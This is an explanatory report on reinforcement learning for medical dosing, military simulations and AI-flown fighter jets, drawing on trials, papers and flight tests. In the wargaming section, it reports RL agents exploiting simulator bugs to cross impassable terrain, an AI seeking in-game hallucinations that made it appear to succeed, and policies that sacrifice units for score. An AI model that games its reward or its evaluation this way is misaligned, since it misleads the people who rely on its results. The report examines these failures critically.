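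Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained GLUCOSE, the model in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, on the records of 5,228 patients. On 920 other patients, they estimated its average reward at 0.0, against −1.29 for the clinicians. On 649 patients in an external dataset, they estimated −0.63 for GLUCOSE and −1.02 for the clinicians. GLUCOSE's lead shrank by about 70%, from 1.29 to 0.39, which suggests that much of its advantage depended on the data it was trained on.

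Reviewers also judged the model's doses to be about as safe and acceptable as those of senior clinicians, or better. But all of this testing used past cases. Mount Sinai's *AI-Driven Model Supports Safer and More Precise Blood Sugar Management* lists clinical trials as a future step and notes that the model does not yet account for what patients eat.

Most RL dosing research is at this stage. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) reviewed work on treatments including anaesthesia, ventilation and cancer drugs, and found many policies learned from records but few tested prospectively. *TECM* (2025) used RL to propose a strategy for treating surgical patients with sepsis with heparin, which prevents blood clots.

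### Insulin pumps that work by themselves

Closed-loop insulin systems already change doses without anyone approving each change. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a controller adjusts the pump. People use these systems at home, mostly for type 1 diabetes.

The leading automated insulin pumps use established control methods. Tandem's Control-IQ and Insulet's Omnipod 5 predict glucose levels and adjust insulin accordingly. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G builds on a method that responds to how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. The makers do not present these controllers as RL. No authorised pump is publicly known to use RL, though companies keep many details of their algorithms secret.

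Limits outside the prediction step restrict how much insulin the pump can deliver. Suppose a person's glucose is 200 mg/dL, the target is 110 and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 45. The correction is 90 / 45 = 2 units. If 1.5 units from an earlier dose are still active, the controller should give only 0.5, because adding the full 2 units could push glucose far too low an hour or two later. A cap on the delivery rate also helps protect the person if the prediction is wrong.

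RL would have to improve on this. *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that researchers train RL dosing agents on virtual patients, often in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts for preclinical tests. But engineers who have a glucose model good enough to train an agent can also use such a model to build a conventional predictive controller, which is easier to inspect.

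### The AI Clinician in London

In 2018, the developers of the AI Clinician, the sepsis system trained on American intensive care records, announced plans to test it in British hospitals and turn it into a product. Imperial College London has since registered three studies that are easy to confuse.

| Study | Who saw the advice | Size | Public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| XP1 | Off-duty doctors, reviewing batches of patient data | 15 planned | Recruiting at one of two sites when last listed |
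| XP2 | Doctors on duty, on a computer at the bedside | 64 planned, counting doctors and patients together | Not yet enrolling, or unknown |
| Simulation study | Doctors treating a mannequin, with invented advice | 38 doctors | Completed and published |

The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a study that would begin in shadow mode and show the system's advice to clinicians in a second stage. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* gives the study's planned size, and a copy of the registration on Syfrah, a trial directory, lists the site that was recruiting.

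Displaying the advice seems to have been moved to a separate study, XP2, in four intensive care units. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the study as a test of whether the system can run in real time, before a large randomised trial that would measure outcomes. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* gives June 2023 as the expected completion date and lists the study's status as unknown.

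Neither XP1 nor XP2 appears to have any published results. There is no public evidence that any patient has received a dose because the AI Clinician recommended it.

The team defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022). According to the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*, the researchers compared how often the system and human clinicians broke safety rules written by experts, then retrained the system with a penalty for each breach. The retrained version was safer in the four hazard scenarios. Zhao warns against relying on penalties alone to prevent doses that a patient must never receive.

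### Would a doctor catch a bad dose?

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six sepsis cases, choosing doses before and after seeing advice on a screen. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and made it unsafe in two of the six cases, for example by recommending a large increase in vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

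Doctors were asked whether they would stop a recommendation that a machine was about to carry out. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if requests for a senior opinion are included. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones.

These rates would have different consequences in a hospital, where a usable system would rarely give dangerous advice. If 1% of 10,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors would stop 83 of the 100 unsafe ones, let 17 through, and stop about 2,870 safe ones. They might do worse in practice, since people tend to become less watchful when errors are rare. In the study, a third of the advice was unsafe, nobody was in a hurry, and the doctors knew that the tool had never been tested prospectively.

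Unsafe advice also seems to have influenced what doctors prescribed. The vasopressor doses they chose shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. A doctor can reject an extreme dose and still prescribe more than before. When the "nurse" argued for the unsafe advice, two junior doctors changed their minds and let it go ahead.

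Explanations did not obviously help. Eye-tracking worked for half the doctors. When the advice was unsafe, these doctors looked more at the AI screen, but not more at the explanations or the patient's chart.

A larger experiment found that doctors can also improve on poor advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, 228 American critical care physicians chose treatments for cases designed to be difficult. The advice came from a model that ranks treatments by predicted risk of death, not from RL. An expert panel had rated the options beforehand.

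Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Those shown a single recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. Always following the recommendation would have produced an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time. Physicians picked exactly the recommended treatment more often than they would have without advice (26.8% against 8.0%), and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. But when the advice was poor, many chose a neighbouring option, such as slightly more fluid, which was often better. An estimate of a policy's performance that assumes doctors will follow it exactly can therefore be too high or too low.

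Doctors can also ignore good advice. Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues interviewed doctors and nurses at three London hospitals about the AI Clinician for *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management* (2024). The clinicians preferred suggestions that matched their own view, and wanted a colleague's opinion when a suggestion didn't. One nurse could not see why the system kept a patient on a low vasopressor dose after blood pressure had reached its target. HospiMedica's *AI-Based System to Recommend Clinical Treatments for Sepsis Patients in ICU* reports that in an earlier study, most clinicians accepted some parts of the system's advice and rejected others, and they doubted advice that contradicted their training.

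That caution is sensible with an unproven system, but it removes most of the possible benefit. If doctors follow the policy only when they already agree with it, patients get the same care they would have had anyway. The policy can improve care only when doctors disagree with it, and then they usually can't tell a better idea from a mistake. Doctors also have a personal reason to keep to their usual practice. In a study by Shared CAIRE, a research project on AI decision tools, clinicians and patient actors all expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened.

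Checking the advice also takes time. The American physicians spent a median of 106 seconds on each case. At that speed, staff in a 20-bed unit with new advice for each patient every four hours would spend about three and a half hours a day checking 120 recommendations. With hourly advice, they would spend about 14 hours.

### Getting a dosing policy authorised

In the United States, some software that advises clinicians falls outside the FDA's rules for medical devices. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. An RL policy that offers a dose and an estimated value would have difficulty meeting that condition. Software that controls a pump is a device whether or not a clinician can review its recommendations.

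*Transforming sepsis management* cites evaluations in which fewer than 10% of FDA-authorised AI devices had support from prospective clinical trials, so authorisation doesn't mean that a trial has shown a benefit.

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022, lets the FDA agree to certain changes in advance. The plan must describe each change, its risks and how the manufacturer will test it. An insulin adviser's plan might allow retraining every six months on new patients if the maximum dose stays the same and the new version causes no more low readings in a fixed set of tests. The manufacturer could then release that version without a new application. It could not use the plan to extend the product to children if the FDA had authorised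 it only for adults.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation classifies software that informs treatment decisions by how much harm a wrong decision could do. The top class, III, includes closed-loop systems and software whose advice could lead to death or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess such products before they go on sale. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI in devices that need this assessment as high-risk. *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* lists transparency, human oversight and monitoring after sale among the Act's requirements. Like the American plans, the Act allows changes that the provider specified and had assessed at the start.

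For both systems, a frozen policy with occasional tested updates is a better fit than one that changes every night. To detect a rise in severe low blood sugar from 1% to 2% of patients, with the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 2,300 patients on each version. A policy that changed nightly would go through several hundred versions before one hospital had treated that many patients. Nasdaq can retrain its order timer weekly partly because it can compare versions by replaying past orders. A hospital cannot compare dosing policies this way because it cannot treat the same patients again under a new version.

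A frozen policy also needs monitoring. Zhao recommends tracking its choices, its results in different groups of patients and how often clinicians override it, then reviewing the policy or returning to an earlier version if these drift. To return to an earlier version, a hospital needs to have kept one, along with a record of which version recommended each dose.

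## What do armed forces use reinforcement learning for in simulation?

Armed forces want RL to do four jobs in simulation: play the enemy in training, search for new tactics, compare plans, and train software that will later control real vehicles. Nearly all of this work is still research. There seems to be no public record of an RL agent in regular service as a training opponent or a planning tool. The first three jobs don't involve a weapon, but officers and equipment buyers may act on what a simulation appears to show.

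A combat simulator is a program that moves units around a map and calculates what they detect, hit and lose. A wargame is a strategy game that represents a conflict, and officers often play it by hand with maps and markers. By convention, Blue is the home side and Red is the enemy.

### Who wants it, and for what

Fighter pilots do much of their training against computer-controlled aircraft. Developers usually write the behaviour of these aircraft by hand, using what experienced pilots tell them (Strand, Gorton and colleagues, 2023, *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)*). The aircraft are often so predictable that instructors have to step in and control them. The system from Strand and colleagues at FFI, Norway's defence research establishment, lets researchers train opponents with standard RL software and connect them to other military simulators. Armed forces have barely started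 to use AI of any kind in large exercises. NATO recently used it to help organise a major exercise, for the first time and on a small scale (Magnuson, 2026, *NATO Wants More AI to Streamline Training, Simulation*).

The search for tactics is also slow manual work. For some fighters, American experts enter manoeuvres and missile shots into a program called JAAM, which calculates the result, and they repeat this until they find a tactic that works. *Application of Reinforcement Learning to Air-to-Air Fighter Tactics*, from the US Naval Postgraduate School, uses an RL agent for this search. The agent can choose only actions that a human pilot could be expected to carry out.

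One use is to help planners compare courses of action, the military term for candidate plans. Government laboratories and their contractors build most of the published prototypes. The consultancy Frazer-Nash developed one for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, and the US Army Research Laboratory has trained "artificial commanders" in two simulators. *AGAMOTTO* (2026) presents a newer framework for generating and evaluating tactical plans when time is short.

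DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is the main public sponsor of work on real vehicles. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022) describes DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which was designed to take algorithms from a simulator to small drones and then to full-size aircraft. The programme led to the X-62A test flights.

### RAND's missions against air defences

The research institute RAND tested RL on a planning problem in AFSIM, a standard Pentagon combat simulator. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, connected AFSIM to open-source learning software and set up highly simplified missions against surface-to-air missiles. The agents controlled strike aircraft and supporting aircraft that could jam the missile radar or act as decoys. They learned to cooperate, with the strike aircraft taking advantage of the jamming or the decoy.

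Training was inefficient and sometimes collapsed, meaning that an improving policy suddenly became much worse. An agent in a simulator produces its own training data, so one bad update can cause it to make bad decisions and then train on the results, which makes recovery difficult.

Zhang and colleagues considered Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) a step towards solving this. PPO compares the new probability of an action with the old one:

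ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

It then maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

A is how much better the action turned out than the agent expected, and "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. Suppose an agent turns towards the missile site 10% of the time, and a few lucky attempts make this look excellent. With ε = 0.2, a common setting, the agent gains nothing in that update by raising the probability above 12%. If the good results were due to luck, later attempts can correct the mistake before it dominates the policy.

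The reward caused a different problem, because small changes to it could alter the agents' behaviour drastically. For example, suppose an attack either destroys the missile site, for 1 point, or loses the aircraft, for a penalty of c points, while staying away scores zero. The agent should attack only if its chance of success is above

c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, that threshold is 50%. With c = 10, it is 91%, and an agent whose odds never reach that level will learn to stay at base. Someone has to decide how many missile sites an aircraft and its crew are worth. Zhang and colleagues warn that the reward must capture both the commander's intent and the acceptable risk.

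The researchers expected trained agents to cope fairly easily with changes in the number and position of units. But they could not tell how much computing power a realistic mission would need, with dozens of aircraft and other platforms facing dozens of missile sites.

### Why larger battles are so much harder

Later work has run into the same difficulty. Abmarl's *AI-Enabled Conflict Simulation* describes using 136 million training steps to teach one agent to reach a point on the map in JCATS, a conflict simulator from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

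Much of the computation needed for training comes from the number of possible situations. With six units on each side, enlarging the board from 25 hexagons to 100 multiplies the ways to place the units by about 17 million. In *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, Black and Darken (2025) report that they had trained RL agents successfully on boards of up to 5 × 5 but did not expect them to do well at 10 × 10. They write that RL has yet to surpass people or hand-written programs in the more complex simulations used for wargaming. Black works at the US Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory and Darken at the Naval Postgraduate School.

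Their solution is to have RL decide where units go and a script control how they move and shoot. Each RL "manager" directs three units by choosing one of 49 overlapping areas on the board, each made up of a central hexagon and the two rings of hexagons around it. The units take the shortest route to that area and attack any enemy that comes within range on the way. Once inside, they follow a conventional script that chooses their targets and moves. The manager chooses again only when all its surviving units have arrived, so it makes far fewer decisions than an agent that controls every move.

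The manager's reward is

R = max(S − P, 0) × (current strength / original strength) + B

S is the score the manager's units have earned, P is a 25-point penalty for choosing the same area as another manager, and B is a 25-point bonus on the last turn. If the units earn 100 points and keep 240 of their original 300 strength points, the reward is 80. The reward never goes below zero, so a manager whose units score −10 gets the same immediate reward as one whose units score −200, and the heavier defeat affects the manager only by reducing its later rewards.

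Black and Darken trained five sets of agents, using different random scenarios for each. The script alone controlled the opponent in every test game. The table gives Blue's average score under each kind of control.

| Training run | Script alone | RL controls every unit | RL manager with scripted units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −19.9 | −572.3 | 692.1 |
| 2 | −63.7 | −366.2 | 671.1 |
| 3 | 162.1 | −334.0 | 580.4 |
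| 4 | −117.2 | −693.2 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 262.9 | −1,051.1 | 493.1 |
| Average | 44.8 | −603.4 | 490.0 |

Black and Darken give the script's average as −0.9, but the five results they list average 44.8. The hybrid's lead over the script, about 445 points, equals the score for holding a board's only city for 18 or 19 of the game's 40 phases.

Each score averages 100,000 games, so the margins of error look tiny, but they don't reflect the differences between training runs, where the hybrid's lead ranged from 130 to 735 points. The managers also faced the same script in testing as in training. Each training run cycled through ten scenarios, and Black and Darken reused the training random seed in testing, so the test scenarios were probably the same ten. The experiment is good evidence that dividing the work this way makes learning easier, but it doesn't show how the hybrid would do against an opponent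 that behaves differently.

### Predicting how an enemy will respond

Frazer-Nash's tool for Dstl takes a Blue plan and trains a Red agent to defeat it. In the NATO conference paper *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, Chance, Pender and colleagues tested it on two invented scenarios.

In one scenario, Blue's armoured units advance on two bridges under the protection of air defences, and Red has to destroy them all before the units reach the bridges. The agent, playing Red, trained for 40 million steps, which took about 16 hours including the tests. It won 91% of 200 test runs, compared with 27% for a plan written by a person. It learned to hold its aircraft at the edge of the Blue missiles' range until they could all attack the air defences at once, and to protect the ground station that received its satellite's reports.

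The other scenario used Command: Modern Operations, a detailed commercial simulator that several armed forces use. Red defends a stretch of coast against a Blue force that always follows the same plan. Chance and colleagues added a "curiosity" reward, which the agent earns by reaching situations that a second neural network fails to predict. The second network keeps learning, so familiar situations stop earning the reward. With both rewards, the agent won 85% of its games, outperforming agents trained on the ordinary reward alone by 18% and on curiosity alone by 14%.

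Neither win rate is the probability that a real enemy would succeed. The agent in the bridge scenario had fought 17,587 practice campaigns, while a real commander cannot rehearse against Blue's actual plan and may not know it. Chance and colleagues also acknowledge that a real Red commander might refuse to take the agent's risks. They present the results as examples of high-risk strategies that Blue should be ready for.

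### Winning through the simulator's mistakes

Training reinforces any behavior that raises an agent's reward, whether the behavior is a clever tactic or exploits a programming error in the simulation. For example, if an error lets vehicles drive through a mountain and doing so raises the reward, the agent will learn to do it.

The US Army Research Laboratory has trained agents on a simulated brigade attack called TigerClaw, in which the Blue force has to cross a wadi, or dry riverbed, with few crossing points. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes versions of the scenario built in an adapted version of the video game StarCraft II and in OpSim, a military planning simulator. It also reports that an agent in early experiments exploited a simulator fault that let armoured vehicles cross impassable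 terrain. In a scenario like TigerClaw, that would remove the hardest part of the problem.

Goecks and colleagues found that researchers often miss such exploits during training and discover them only by studying the finished policy closely. The reward rises in the same way whether the agent is learning tactics or learning to exploit a bug. The problem also occurs outside military software. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour. In one, an AI system playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game that made it appear to have succeeded.

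In OpSim, the RL commander lost an average of 0.4 units per battle and destroyed 8.4 enemy units, while a commander that followed rules written by military experts lost about 4 and destroyed 5.4. The RL commander achieved this by fighting only with its most lethal units, such as companies with Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, and keeping vulnerable ones out of the battle. The casualty figures don't show whether this is sound tactics or whether OpSim understates what an armoured force loses by leaving its other units behind.

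Goecks and colleagues conclude that RL can outperform human and doctrine-based opponents, which seems to contradict Black and Darken, but the two claims rest on different evidence. The Army study compared the agent with only one person, over ten games of the adapted StarCraft II, and the agent did slightly better. The OpSim result is stronger, but it covers one scenario and one set of rules.

### How a false lesson could spread

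Armed forces use simulations to decide how to fight and what to buy, so an error in a simulation can do harm even if no agent is ever used outside it. *Reinforcement learning for autonomous and novel behavior in OneSAF* (Kelly, Pevey and Roach, 2025) proposes adding RL to a US Army simulator to develop new tactics, evaluate technology and define requirements for equipment.

Suppose a simulator gives a radar jammer twice its real range, and an agent learns to send strike aircraft in behind a single jammer, winning 80% of 10,000 simulated battles. The margin of error is less than one percentage point, but it doesn't account for the incorrect range, which is the same in every battle. Analysts might recommend the formation to the people who write doctrine, the official guidance on how forces should fight. A procurement office might use the same runs to justify buying more jammers and fewer decoys.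 The doctrine writers and the procurement office might not know that the result depended on the incorrect range.

An RL agent is more likely to find such an error than a human player, because it searches for whatever scores highest. A person who has flown with real jammers may never try a formation that depends on an impossible jamming range.

Flaws in a simulator could mislead a commander within hours. If a quirk of the simulator leads a tool like Frazer-Nash's to predict that Red will attack from the south-west, Blue may move its air defences there and weaken another side without good reason. Pilots could also learn to defend against the wrong manoeuvres if they practise against an agent that turns faster than any real aircraft.

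### Why it is hard to check the model against war

A simulated war is harder to check than a simulated house because there is very little real combat to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues note that air forces have flown few real missions against air defences, and that virtually all of them succeeded. If 50 missions all succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would still extend to about 7%, so a simulator that predicted a 1% failure rate and one that predicted 6% would both fit the record. Those missions also provide little evidence of how the same aircraft would do against newer missiles or a better-trained enemy.

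Opponents also adapt, so even a perfect model of last year's enemy may be out of date, and using a successful tactic gives the enemy a reason to change. A trained agent has usually learned to beat one scripted opponent or a small set of them. Training against more varied opponents would help, but researchers can include only the variations they think of.

A policy that wins may also behave unlike any real enemy. Real leaders misread each other, and Davis and Bracken (2022) argue in *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling* that AI used in wargames should reflect how adversaries reason under uncertainty and with false impressions. They also want it to recognise that a conflict can escalate into a catastrophe with no winner. Common rewards don't account for that possibility. In the Army's StarCraft II experiment, destroying an enemy unit earned 10 points and losing one cost 10. Apart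 from any points for ground, a battle in which each side lost ten units therefore scored the same as one in which nobody fired.

Researchers can still check a winning plan by running it in a second simulator that another team built, where the same bug is unlikely to appear. The Norwegian system already allows an agent to learn in one simulator and operate in another with a different level of detail. Agreement between two simulators would be weak evidence, however, if both took their weapon data from the same source. Researchers can also change doubtful assumptions, such as the jammer's range, and see whether the plan still wins.

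### Speed against misplaced confidence

The case for RL is that it can try far more options than a staff can. The Army's OpSim agent fought 212,000 battles in 44 hours, and its designers did not have to specify any tactics in advance. Goecks and colleagues point out that older planning programs needed expensive manual changes whenever a new weapon or tactic appeared. An RL agent can train again instead. Even the exploits are somewhat useful, because each one reveals a fault that developers can fix.

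Critics worry that agents make choices nobody can explain and that people trust those choices too much. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* includes operators' overconfidence and test procedures that cannot properly evaluate AI in its list of serious risks that are not commonly recognised. An agent may also make choices that a commander would not accept. Goecks and colleagues found that their policies would sacrifice units for a higher final score. The researchers penalised losses but found it difficult to balance that penalty against the mission's other goals. In OpSim, the agent lost 1 point for each destroyed friendly unit and, at every step, 0.01 points per kilometre from its goal. Ten steps of delay at 10 kilometres from the goal therefore lowered its score as much as losing a unit.

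Tools for explaining the agents are improving. Chance and colleagues used replays and maps of where units spent their time to work out what their agent was doing. Li and Castor (2026), in *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, trained models to predict the winner of simulated two-against-two air battles between autonomous agents, using 53 features such as distance, speed and remaining missiles. The best model overall was right 91.7% of the time. Li and Castor also tested whether such models could spot tactical errors and novel game plans. These methods can help an analyst find the moment that decided a battle, but they rely on the same simulated runs, so any faults in the simulator affect their results too.

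The risk of relying on a simulated result depends on how the planner uses it. If an agent finds a way to defeat the friendly force's plan, officers can replay the attack and judge whether an enemy could carry it out. They don't need to understand the neural network, and they lose only some time if the attack turns out to be impossible. Choosing one plan over another because it wins 85% of simulated battles rather than 75% is much riskier, because the simulator and the simulated enemy must be accurate enough for that gap to reflect a real difference between the plans. No published study has shown such accuracy for an RL opponent.

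*Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems* (Bunch, Hou and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report for the Pentagon's research and engineering office, examines the most ambitious use, RL for command at the operational level. At this level, a long and complex process leads to a few decisions with large consequences. Bunch and colleagues drew on scenarios and an expert workshop. They found many proposed solutions to individual problems, but none that covered all the problems a broad application would probably have.

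Several of those problems grow with the size of the task. A broader application needs more training data, a larger simulation and a more complicated reward, and the Pentagon has trouble hiring and keeping people with the skills to build them. People may also trust RL only with processes they already carry out, because they cannot reasonably judge the output of anything larger. That would rule out many of the uses where a machine could add most to what a human staff can do. Bunch and colleagues advised the Pentagon to establish where RL has an advantage over existing technology, and to start with narrow applications, which may carry less risk and could later help train broader ones.

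## What changes when an agent trained in a combat simulator controls an aircraft?

In a real aircraft, an agent trained in simulation has to follow safety rules, work with inexact information and fly a jet that responds a little differently from the simulated one. The best-documented attempt, made in the United States, began with a simulated competition and has since put AI agents in control of a modified F-16, always with a safety pilot aboard.

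### A 5–0 win in the simulator

DARPA ran the AlphaDogfight Trials to test whether software could learn dogfighting, close-range combat between aircraft. It chose eight teams, ranging from a university research institute to Lockheed Martin. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and a set of practice opponents, including one that learned by playing against earlier versions of itself.

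The final took three days in August 2020. According to *AlphaDogfight Trials*, the teams' agents fought the laboratory's agents on the first day and one another on the second. The best four then met in a knockout, which Heron Systems won by beating Lockheed Martin 16–4. Heron's agent then won all five fights against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, who flew in a virtual-reality headset.

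Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe Lockheed's agent, which also beat a graduate of the course 5–0. It set the throttle and flight controls 50 times a second. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and within one degree of straight ahead. The damage per second was

D = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

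where d is the distance in feet, so a shot from 500 feet did twice as much damage as one from 1,750.

Head-on attacks worked well under these rules. Heron's agent won mostly with very accurate shots as the two jets first met. Two jets approaching each other at a combined 1,200 miles per hour (1,760 feet per second) cross the whole firing zone in 1.4 seconds, then have 0.3 seconds to avoid a collision. The scoring that Pope and colleagues describe had no penalty for a near miss. The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) described Heron's agent as "playing chicken" with the other jets.

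The agents also received the opponent's exact position, speed and direction, which the organisers called unrealistic. If the opponent is 3,000 feet away and crossing at 600 feet per second, a position reading that is a tenth of a second old is off by 60 feet. The firing cone at that distance reaches only 52 feet from its centre, so an agent aiming at the old position would miss.

### Into a modified F-16

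DARPA had planned to try the agents on small drones next, but it went straight to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. In December 2022, agents from four developers flew it against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations, and it does not describe those differences. AFRL's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Agents Successfully Pilot Fighter Jet* (2023) counts 12 flights that month, including those of a second programme that tested combat at longer range.

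In September 2023 the X-62A spent two weeks flying against a crewed F-16. It began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the official account, reports 21 test flights in total, over which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The safety pilots could disengage the AI at any time, but never had to during the dogfights. According to Defense News (2024), the two safety pilots switched between agents to compare them, and engineers sometimes uploaded new software during a flight.

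Officials refused to disclose how often the AI won, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, had said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but did not make clear whether he meant the flights or simulations. DARPA's programme manager said the purpose was to show that the Air Force could test such agents safely, and the published evidence is relevant only to that claim.

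The tests continued in 2024, and in May Kendall rode in the X-62A as it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

### Putting the training rules into the software

Human pilots follow strict safety rules in practice fights, but the 2020 agents had not learned them. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers, gives two of the rules for the X-62A, which had to stay above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft. Breaking either of these "knock-it-off" rules would end the fight. In the 2020 simulator, the minimum altitude was 1,000 feet.

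One way to teach such a rule is through the reward. At every step, Lockheed's 2020 agent received

r = −4 × [1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−(h − 1,300)/20))]

where h is its height in feet. It lost 0.03 points at 1,400 feet, 2 points at 1,300 and almost 4 at 1,000, so the penalty rose steeply before the agent reached the floor. A penalty discourages a breach but does not rule it out. Pope and colleagues evaluated 13 versions of the agent, all of which used this penalty in at least part of their training. In 30 of 3,900 simulated fights, the agent lost by flying below the floor. The version that Lockheed entered in the final had no such losses in 300 fights.

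The alternative is to have separate software enforce a hard limit by overriding the agent's commands. In April 2026 the Air Force tested what seems to be such a limit on the X-62A. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes "enhanced safety rules" that stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users.

Public accounts of the 2023 flights don't separate the rules in the agents' reward from those enforced outside it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes a Defense Department list of rules the agents had to follow, including avoiding the ground and other aircraft, keeping within the jet's physical limits, and having a clear line of fire. The department says the team developed its methods "in advance of formal verification methods", so the team relied on training and testing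 rather than a mathematical proof that the agents would comply.

DARPA says the AI never broke the training rules, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Shield AI describes the goal as "near-zero" violations. Neither has published a full list of the rules or explained how the team counted violations. A count also doesn't show how close the aircraft came to breaking a rule, because passes at 1,010 feet and 3,000 feet both count as zero violations. Reporting the smallest separation in each pass would be more informative.

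### Narrowing the gap

A common way to prepare an agent for a real aircraft is to vary the simulator during training, a technique called domain randomisation. In one practice fight the jet might be slightly heavier, and in the next its sensors might be noisier or its controls slower to respond. The agent then can't depend on one exact model of the aircraft. Pope and colleagues listed domain randomisation as future work, along with incomplete information about the opponent.

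Changing the computer could change the result. On a different type of graphics processor, the same network with the same inputs gave outputs that differed by about a millionth. At 50 decisions a second, these differences built up until some wins became losses. To address this, Lockheed cut the inputs to six decimal places and the commands to two. Shield AI runs its agents on the aircraft's own hardware on the ground before they fly.

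An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and turning forces it can withstand. Limits on the envelope protect the airframe, and they probably also help the agent, because a simulator is likely to be least accurate at the extremes.

Flight tests then show what the simulator got wrong, including any errors an agent has learned to exploit. The Army's simulated armour, for example, exploited errors involving impassable terrain. Pilots found that Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested tying its closing speed to its distance from the target, and engineers added this to the training. The company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety. According to a DARPA video, the team sometimes changed the flight control software within a day.

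### Missiles, live sensors and drones in 2026

In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that its own agent had flown the X-62A in missile-evasion tests called Have Remy. The Air Force's Test Pilot School, which operates the aircraft, took part, and its students helped define the scenario. But the performance claims that The Aviationist quotes all come from Lockheed. They include more than 100 test points, billions of simulated missions in training, software updates within hours and "robust sim-to-real transfer" of the evasion skill. The Aviationist gives no success rate and says it is unclear whether engineers retrained the agent between flights.

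A test in April 2026, Have Heat, more directly addressed the perfect information that agents had in 2020. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that earlier X-62A flights typically used simulated sensor data so that engineers could study one problem at a time. In Have Heat, the agent used a real infrared sensor to find and approach a T-38 jet, and the Air Force's account confirms that it steered by the live data. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights but not the number of attempts. An intercept is a simpler task than a dogfight because it ends once the fighter is in a good position. None of these accounts mentions RL, though the agent's training on billions of simulated missions suggests it.

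The Air Force wants to use this experience in Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Kendall has said that DARPA's results contributed to the decision to go ahead with the drones. The Aviationist expects the first ones to taxi, take off, patrol and land on their own, and later ones to evade missiles. In August 2026, Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts* reported that the Air Force might reduce the number of competitors for the second batch that year.

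The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* gives a target date of 1 October 2027, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials have since set nearer deadlines for the work.

### What a run of safe flights leaves open

Twenty-one flights are too few to establish that a failure is rare. Even if all of them had tested the same policy and none had failed, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would extend to about 16% per flight. Lowering that upper limit to one in 1,000 would take roughly 3,700 flights without a failure.

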